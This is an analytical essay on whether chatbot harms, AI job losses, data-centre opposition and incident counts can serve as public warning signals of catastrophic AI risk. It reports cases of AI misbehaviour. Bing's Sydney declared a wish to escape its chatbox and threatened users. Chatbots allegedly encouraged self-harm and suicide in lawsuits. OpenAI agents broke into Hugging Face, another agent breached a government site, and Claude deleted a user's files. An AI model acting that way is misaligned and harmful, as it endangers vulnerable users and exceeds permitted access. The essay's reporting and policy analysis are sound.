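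## Chatbots in daily life and the harms linked to them

More than a billion people use AI, so they can judge it partly from their own experience, which nobody could do with the ozone layer. They mostly use chatbots for help with things like emails, homework or recipes. A small number of users have had far worse experiences, and the families of some people who died after conversations with chatbots have sued the companies.

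### How much a user can learn

Using a chatbot teaches people how it normally behaves, but little about its rare failures. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 turns seriously alarming. Someone who has ten conversations a day would wait about 27 years, on average, for one. But if a billion people each have one conversation a day, about 10,000 of them will have an alarming one every day. Nearly all users could then say they had never had an alarming conversation, while journalists would have a steady supply of frightening cases to report.

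People can also only judge the products that companies release. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved an internal OpenAI model, which nobody could have learned about by chatting with ChatGPT.

### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft began testing a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. A week later, Roose (2023) wrote in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that he had changed his mind.

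The chatbot had told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Fortune (2023) reported that the newspaper put the story on its front page, and that when Roose asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a person, it replied that it wanted to be alive, to escape the chatbox and to "destroy whatever I want". Sydney also threatened to kill users or report them to the police.

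For many people, Sydney was the first AI product that seemed to have aims of its own. Although the testers were spread over more than 169 countries, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* describes them as a select group, so most people knew Sydney only from the news.

The alarm faded partly because Microsoft had a simple fix. TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* reports that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or push it away from its intended tone. Microsoft therefore limited the length of conversations, and later reported a cap of six turns. The chatbot was also popular, and 71 per cent of users gave its answers a thumbs-up.

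*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) offered a more reassuring explanation, comparing Roose's conversation to improvised theatre, in which performers go along with whatever scene their partner suggests. Roose had invited the chatbot to describe its dark side.

The threats were also funny, because everyone knew that Sydney could not carry them out. They would be less funny from an AI agent that can send emails and run code. Branwen argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that Microsoft's patches fixed nothing fundamental. People later reported Sydney-like behaviour from other companies' models, possibly because those models had learned from the published conversations. By then Sydney was an old joke, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

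### Deaths and lawsuits

In 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. She alleged that it was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families sued over sexual content, or alleged that the chatbots had encouraged self-harm, suicide or violence. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Because of the settlements, no court will decide in those cases whether the chatbots were to blame.

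OpenAI faces a growing number of similar cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more in October 2026. One complaint alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, into philosophical conversations that led to his suicide. His father says the conversations convinced Mathias that he could not live a good life. The other two plaintiffs survived and say that months of conversations with ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a separate suit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

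The deaths are certain, and some families have detailed records of the conversations. Habib's father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Proving that the conversations caused a death is much harder, because suicide usually has several causes. The families also don't yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

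The number of users who die by suicide cannot show whether chatbots cause deaths either. At a rate of ten suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the global rate, there would be about 100,000 suicides a year among a billion users even if chatbots had no effect. Chatbots could be causing some deaths and preventing others without changing the total much.

Research on milder harm is also hard to interpret. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. People who felt less connected to others, as measured more broadly, went on to use chatbots more. Loneliness may therefore be partly a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

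### Bankruptcy, product changes and new laws

Character.AI added pop-up messages that direct users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though they could still make stories and videos.

A year later, the company filed for bankruptcy to sell its business under court supervision. Once valued at $1 billion, it reported assets of $50 million to $100 million. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company was also competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and both its founders had left for Google. The bankruptcy is not evidence that the families' claims are true.

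In September 2026, without waiting for the courts, California enacted a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law. California will also require developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits.

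New York followed on 28 October with a law that bans 12 types of "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a chatbot must not flatter a child, encourage secrecy or suggest that it is a real person with emotions. Penalties can include shutting down the chatbot. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies will also have to check users' ages and offer at least one method that does not need a government identity document. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. One policy analyst warned that parts of it are worded so broadly that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and banned behaviour begins.

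### Evidence that use lowers fear

People who like AI are more likely to use it, so a survey showing that users fear AI less would not prove that using it had reduced their fear. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not.

For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three short tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards, those encouraged to use it were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

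A laboratory experiment by Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025), reported in *Use matters*, also found that using ChatGPT in three 20-minute sessions made people more accepting of AI. The effect was larger when participants explored what the chatbot could do than when they used it for a practical purpose. Some came away with uncritical beliefs about what AI would achieve.

Whether this reassurance extends to catastrophic risk is less clear. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the participants talked briefly to one, which made them less afraid of the chatbot itself and of familiar uses such as medicine, but not of more abstract or speculative uses of AI. However, the study was small. If the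 two groups were equal in size, a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the British one.

All three experiments tested brief use, and the British study's tasks were designed to show what ChatGPT does well. Everyone in that study already had a ChatGPT account, although only 30 per cent used it weekly. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, notes that opinions may change as companies use AI more widely.

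### Evidence that use raises concern

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults, taken in July and on 1 August 2026. The share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in late 2024 to 72 per cent, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Half were worried about AI, as were 48 per cent of those who used it every day.

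Daily users made up 27 per cent of adults, so about 51 per cent of everyone else must have been worried. The three-point gap is surprisingly small. If people who like AI are more likely to use it every day, daily users should be noticeably less worried even if using it has no effect on them. Daily use may make some people more worried, or many daily users may have had little choice, since 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

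The rise in anger does not show that using AI makes people angry. The share of adults who had tried AI grew by 22 percentage points. If trying it made each new user 10 points less likely to be angry, anger in the whole population would fall by only about two points (0.22 × 10). News, politics or an employer's decisions could easily outweigh that drop. Politics clearly matters, because confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, although both groups have access to the same chatbots.

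Rutgers used a non-random online sample and does not report following the same people over time. An earlier American survey, the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025), has a similar limitation. It found that negative views of AI's impact rose from 22 to 28 per cent as use for work or study grew from 43 to 50 per cent. It concludes that "familiarity cuts both ways", because people in knowledge and creative work are especially alert to the threat to jobs. But these people may be worried about automation in their field whether or not they use a chatbot.

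*Safety Nudges* (2026), perhaps the closest study to a direct test, examined a browser extension that warns people about risks while they use a chatbot. The warnings made participants more doubtful about the chatbot's replies but left their overall trust in AI largely unchanged. Of the 45 participants who answered follow-up questions, 27 said they had become more cautious or less trusting even without the extension.

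The experiments are better evidence than the surveys, and they suggest that ordinary use lowers fear slightly. They do not show what happens when a chatbot frightens someone. Roose went from enthusiasm to alarm after one long conversation, but he is a single case. An experiment could test this by giving half the participants an AI agent that harmlessly oversteps its instructions, then asking everyone about AI risk a month later.

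People can also find AI more useful and more worrying at the same time. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 per cent of respondents were enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits and 70 per cent were worried about the risks, so at least 47 per cent were both.

### Whether the concern carries over

In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,100 Americans what they would tell the leaders of AI companies. Of these, 63 per cent talked about everyday uses and 20 per cent about long-term threats to humanity. Respondents also raised protecting vulnerable users from harm as a separate subject. They had chosen to talk to an AI, so the percentages do not represent the country, but the results suggest that many people can discuss AI at length without mentioning catastrophe.

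Some campaigners connect the harms linked to chatbots with the wider risks of AI. One of the lawyers in the October cases against OpenAI called them further evidence that the "AI arms race must be stopped". But the laws that followed the deaths have much narrower aims. Their time limits, age checks and bans on flattery protect children from a product, and would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI could support California's law because it left the company free to keep selling ChatGPT and building more capable models.

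Independent audits and liability are the main measures against chatbot harms that could also apply to catastrophic risk. A state that has learned to audit chatbots for risks to children might find it easier to audit companies' most advanced models, though it would need different tests and expertise. The American ban on CFC spray cans was a similar first step, since it covered only the use of CFCs that was easiest to eliminate.

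| Feature | Sydney | Deaths and other harms linked to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | No: it was a single episode | Weakly: people can count lawsuits, but not the deaths that chatbots caused |
| Visible | Yes: anyone could read what the chatbot wrote | Yes: families have told their stories in public |
| Personal | Partly: users could imagine such a conversation, but it harmed few people, if any | Yes: parents can picture their own child |
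| Attributable | Partly: the words came from the chatbot, but people disagreed about what they meant | Disputed: conversations are on record, but their part in the deaths is unproven |
| Timely | Yes: it came years before AI agents could do serious damage | Too late for those who died, in time to protect others |
| Actionable | Yes for the symptom: Microsoft shortened conversations | Yes for child safety, but only weakly for catastrophic risk |

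The families suing AI companies can name the people who died, but there is no estimate of how many deaths chatbots have caused that is comparable to the one made for ozone depletion. In 1987 White House economists could estimate how many Americans would die of skin cancer without controls on CFCs, though nobody could have said which ones.

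## Job losses and data centres as threats felt close to home

Skin cancer made ozone loss personal because almost anyone could imagine getting it. Few adults expect a chatbot to harm them or their children, but most have a job or depend on someone who has one. Losing that job to AI may be the closest equivalent to skin cancer. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are a threat people can also see from the road.

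### What people expect

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026. Seventy per cent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025, and 7 per cent expected an increase. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

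The two polls differ on which age group is the most pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's, 81 per cent of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, and the share fell with each older generation, to 57 per cent of people born before 1946. In Gallup's, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year, but remained below the 84 per cent of people aged 45 to 59. A YouGov survey for CBS News (2026) also found young people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. The wording may explain the difference, though this is only a guess: Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities", which may matter more to someone looking for a first job than the number of jobs, which Gallup asked about. The claim that young people are the most afraid should therefore be treated with caution.

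People are much less worried about their own jobs. Among employed adults in Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier, and 48 per cent were not concerned at all. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer opportunities overall. So far, most workers expect job losses to happen to other people, so the threat is less personal than the headline figure of 70 per cent suggests.

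### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

1. They took monthly records of full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month.
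2. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly do, and split them into five groups.
3. For each age group, they compared how employment in the more and less exposed occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

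The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Across all ages, the economists found no widespread displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

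Measured in the same way throughout, the gap clearly widened, from 15 to 19 per cent in about a year. The headline figures suggested a faster rise, from 13 per cent in August 2025 to 16 per cent that November and 19 per cent in August 2026. They are not comparable, because the first two were adjusted for changes that affected whole firms and the third was not.

### Whether AI caused the gap

American interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both changes could have hurt young programmers even without AI.

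Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations. They found that young people's employment grew by about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the difference was almost identical after they allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

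Education is a bigger problem for the study. When the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank from 18 points to 9. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. So there may be no effect after these adjustments. But exposed jobs are often graduate jobs, so adjusting for education could remove part of a real AI effect along with the effects of other changes on graduates.

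The revised study discusses further objections from other researchers. More and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. A general slowdown in hiring might hit exposed young workers hardest, because they tend to enter the labour market later, with a degree, and need to be hired at that point. In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar gap in jobs that do not need a degree. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, though government administrative data show a broadly consistent pattern.

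In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present their results as descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI has caused. That seems right. The age pattern and the link with automation make AI a good candidate for the cause, but a reasonable person could still attribute most of the gap to something else. In 1986 the cause of the ozone hole was similarly uncertain. Aircraft could fly into the hole and measure the chlorine, whereas economists cannot observe what would have happened to jobs after 2022 without ChatGPT.

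### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The other widely quoted number comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that American employers announce. In November 2026 employers announced 75,321 cuts (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, the most since May (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Since January, employers had attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21 per cent of all cuts and 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

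Total cuts, however, were down by 41 per cent over the same period, and AI's share can grow quickly when other layoffs are falling.

The monthly figures also swing too much to be tracking AI's ability to replace workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that employers attributed about 1,200 job cuts to AI in October, under 3 per cent of that month's total. In November the share was 28 per cent. The jump probably reflects a few large announcements. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, so some of the jobs counted as cut in a given month may last for years.

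Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what drove each cut. Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role. Investors may be happier to hear that a company is reorganising around AI than that it hired too many people or that its customers are buying less. But a company worried about its reputation may replace people with software and call it restructuring. The true number could be well below or well above 142,393.

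Discussing the November figures, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, told The Hill that consumer-goods makers and insurers, and not just technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason for job cuts (reported in Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008. Few consumer-goods makers or insurers sell AI, so they have less reason than technology companies to advertise it.

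Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The comparison helps in judging the effect on total employment, but a dismissed customer-service agent in Florida is unlikely to become an electrician in Ohio. Goldman also found that displaced workers aged 35 and over take about five weeks longer to find a job if they come from an occupation exposed to AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The main difficulty for older workers may be this slow return to work, while for young people it may be getting hired in the first place.

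### The unemployment rate as an emblem

If AI risk needs a famous number, the unemployment rate has several advantages. A government agency publishes it every month, newspapers put it in headlines, and people understand what it means to be out of work. Companies would also find it hard to dismiss as a panel's opinion, which they could do with the AI Safety Clock.

In November 2026, employers blamed AI for more job cuts than in any month since May, yet the unemployment rate fell. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 per cent because it covers only people who have a job or are looking for one, and about 178,000 people had left that group. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly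 weak". CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

A real effect on a small group can also be hard to see in the national unemployment rate. For example, a labour force of 100,000 might include 8,000 people aged 22 to 25. If 57 per cent of them worked in exposed occupations, as in the ADP sample in 2022, they would hold 4,560 such jobs. If AI alone removed 19 per cent of those jobs, about 866 would be lost. Some of the young people who missed out would take other work, go back to studying or stop looking. If a quarter were counted as unemployed, that would be 217 people, raising the national rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

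The payroll study covers 43 months, so the rise would average 0.005 points a month, far less than the 0.1 points to which the government rounds the rate. Even if all 866 became unemployed, the rate would rise by less than 0.9 points over that period, and the figure would not show that AI was the cause.

In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones among 22-to-25-year-olds, so total employment in that age group fell by only 1.9 per cent.

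A large effect would show up eventually, but perhaps when it is hardest to attribute to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman expected the current market, in which firms neither hire nor fire much, to last about another year. If the layoffs then arrive with a recession, the unemployment rate will rise sharply and everyone will be able to blame the recession.

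The employment gap between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI would be a better indicator than the national rate because it is more sensitive to AI. The Stanford team now updates it every month. However, it is much harder to explain to people new to the subject, and it has the weaknesses already described. It is also limited as a signal of catastrophic risk because employment responds to the AI that businesses have adopted. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased and had not displaced any workers.

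### Data centres on the ballot

People can't see or smell AI, but a data centre can be as big as several warehouses, with cooling fans that run all night. In April 2026, Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, voted by roughly two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind. Monterey Park in California then passed a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

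On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one went against data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the results. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three other places banned them outright.

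Forty wins out of 41 exaggerates the opposition, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents are already angry. But in Quinnipiac's national poll in March, 65 per cent of adults still opposed an AI data centre in their community, while 24 per cent supported one. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones.

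Opponents' objections are mostly about money and the local environment. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72 per cent of opponents cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds air pollution, which Black environmental groups had been fighting for years before the elections. In Texas, tax was also an issue. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres may cost $3.3 billion, and quotes an organiser who said rural voters had noticed that the officials closing their schools were giving billions to data centres.

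Quinnipiac offered opponents of data centres only those three reasons, none of which was about AI itself and all of which would also apply to an aluminium smelter. The poll therefore cannot show how many people oppose data centres partly because they dislike AI, though some surely do.

### How job losses and data centres score

| Feature | Job losses | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Partly: official figures exist, but none isolates AI | Yes: anyone with access to the meters can record power and water use |
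| Visible | Weakly: nobody sees the jobs that firms decide not to offer | Yes: people can see and hear the buildings |
| Personal | Partly: most people expect job losses, but fewer than a third of workers worry about their own | Yes: through electricity bills and local water |
| Attributable | Disputed: interest rates, over-hiring and education are rival explanations | Mostly: the building has a known owner, though bills also rise for other reasons |
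| Timely | Unclear: layoffs may wait for a recession, and dangerous systems may not | Yes: companies need planning permission before they build |
| Actionable | Partly: governments can support workers, but they have no agreed way to protect the jobs | Yes: a town can refuse permission |

Data centres score higher on several of these features than the ozone hole did in 1987, but they do so as a sign of high bills and heavy water use. They would score much lower as a sign of catastrophe.

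### Whether the concern carries over

The case for optimism is that jobs and data centres engage people whom warnings about superintelligence never reached. Fox Business and The Intercept, which have little else in common, covered the November votes in much the same spirit. Fox Business's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) stressed electricity costs and local control. The Intercept's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) described voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". A politician who wants to restrain AI companies can now expect support from both audiences. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

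Distrust may also spread from one subject to another. In the CBS News survey, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and these people were especially likely to expect job losses. Large majorities also thought AI companies wanted to replace workers and gain power for themselves. Someone who already believes this is closer to accepting that a company might take a reckless risk with a dangerous model. Some campaigners have tried to use this connection, and message tests have begun with present harms before turning to catastrophe.

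Unlike nearly all other popular policies, a national limit on new data centres would also slow AI down directly, whatever voters' reasons for wanting one. Companies need enormous amounts of computing power to train their most capable models.

The case against is that each concern can be remedied without making AI safer. Suppose a company builds its data centre in a desert, generates its own electricity, recycles its water and generously compensates every worker its product replaces. This would address nearly everything voters objected to in November, but the company's AI model could still escape its developers' control or help someone make a biological weapon. Local bans may even encourage this by pushing companies to places with fewer neighbours.

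The two concerns also conflict. Among people who wanted a data centre nearby, 77 per cent gave job creation as a reason. A building worker who fears unemployment may have more to lose from a ban on data centres than from AI.

Getting rid of CFCs was the remedy for both the personal and the global danger of ozone loss. The AI coalition would stay united in the same way only if its members wanted to slow or stop AI development itself. If they settle for lower bills and better unemployment pay, companies can satisfy most members one at a time.

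The winners in Texas have so far asked for the second kind of measure. According to Ruddock, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the tax exemption, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a pause on construction only until the legislature could pass restrictions. Such a pause would give people worried about catastrophe a chance to ask for safety conditions too. Legislators might not listen, since the voters who elected them had other complaints.

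The Ohio towns agreed on a numerical limit in advance, which AI regulators have found difficult to do. An electricity meter can show whether a data centre uses more than 25 megawatts. But the limit applies equally whether the data centre is used to store family photographs or to train the world's most capable AI model.

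## Incident counts and thresholds agreed in advance

If nobody can find a natural signal of catastrophic AI risk, people may be able to create one. They can count AI incidents and publish the total, as health agencies did with COVID-19 cases. Or they can agree on a limit before anyone reaches it, as the Ohio towns did with electricity.

### Who counts AI incidents

Human editors at the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, review reports of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and check that AI was involved enough for each case to count. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022.

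The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Both models are OpenAI's, which creates a possible conflict of interest when a story is about OpenAI.

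By 12 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Stanford HAI's monthly chart, which excludes the hazards, peaks at 435 incidents in January 2026.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Both counts have risen steeply, but they depend heavily on method. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used the OECD's earlier data and found about 20 cases a month in 2018 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. That peak is nearly twice Stanford HAI's monthly record from two years later. The older figure included hazards, and the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and began reclassifying its earlier cases, so the lower record does not show that the danger fell. The British Antarctic Survey, by contrast, always used the same type of instrument to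 measure ozone at Halley Bay.

The count also depends on what editors choose to look for. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that fake videos around the country's election led him to search its local press for older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the new entries describe incidents from years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

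The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A story that stays in the news may therefore be counted more than once.

Neither total is weighted by severity. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved 700 agents, is number 1604 in the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*. Numbers 1567 and 1568 are for two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. The break-in adds one to the total and the crashes add two. The OECD's list likewise has one entry for an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website and one for Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered.

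The OECD also counts warnings as hazards. In September 2026 it listed a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. It also listed a commitment by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down for safety. Because the hazard count rises when people worry about AI or promise to be careful with it, it cannot be used to show that their worry is justified.

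The biggest gap in incident counts is the lack of a denominator, the amount of AI use that produced the incidents. Suppose 200 million people use AI in one year and the press reports 200 incidents, or one per million users. The next year there are 500 million users and 400 reported incidents, so the count has doubled but the rate has fallen to 0.8 per million. If the press reported one incident in ten in the first year and one in five in the second, the true number was 2,000 in both years, and the true rate fell from 10 per million to 4.

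The OECD's team tried to correct for this by dividing incidents by the number of AI events in the news. In a conference presentation, the OECD reported that this rate was stable even though the total was rising. But the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much AI is used. More stories about Nvidia's share price, for example, would lower the rate without making anyone safer.

A perfectly measured rate per user would let someone judge how likely a chatbot is to give them bad medical advice. It would be less useful for a catastrophe that would affect everyone, because the total number of chances for one to happen matters more, and that total can rise while the rate per user falls.

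### What compulsory reports add

Journalists can only report incidents they hear about. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies cases from the AI Incident Database, found that only 2 per cent occurred before a system's release. But an unreleased model was behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, and the public learned of the attack only because the victim noticed it.

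California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours from 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

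Such laws are still unusual. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Both states exempt the American reports from public records laws, so the public will not see them or be alarmed by them. According to CalMatters (2025), even legislators in California may receive versions with trade secrets removed. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that anonymises and combines the cases. There is a reasonable case for confidentiality, since companies may report more candidly if they don't expect the reports to become public. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could at least exchange the reports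 through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

The definitions are also narrow. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists two kinds of critical safety incident: loss of control of a model and theft of a model, when either causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under another part of the definition. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report.

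With a high threshold and only a handful of companies, the counts will probably be very small. If reportable incidents occur independently at an average rate of three a year, chance alone would produce one or none in about 20 per cent of years, and five or more in about 18 per cent. A rise from one to five could therefore be due to chance, even though it would look dramatic on a graph.

How officials handle reports could also distort the count. Cebrian and colleagues simulated regulators with more reports than they could investigate. When the regulators took the most serious cases first, they dealt with more of the worst risks but neglected problems that ordinary users had raised, which could discourage those users from reporting again. The simulation used assumed reporting rates, so it shows only that this problem is possible.

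### Agreeing on the limit first

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has promised to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such thresholds in their safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that these policies contain firm promises to halt work on or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and that they name the people or committees who decide.

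In May 2025, Anthropic acted on a threshold it had set in advance. Its policy required stricter protection once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company was not sure that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it released the model with filters to block such help and tighter security against theft. These protections did not depend on public alarm or on anyone being harmed first.

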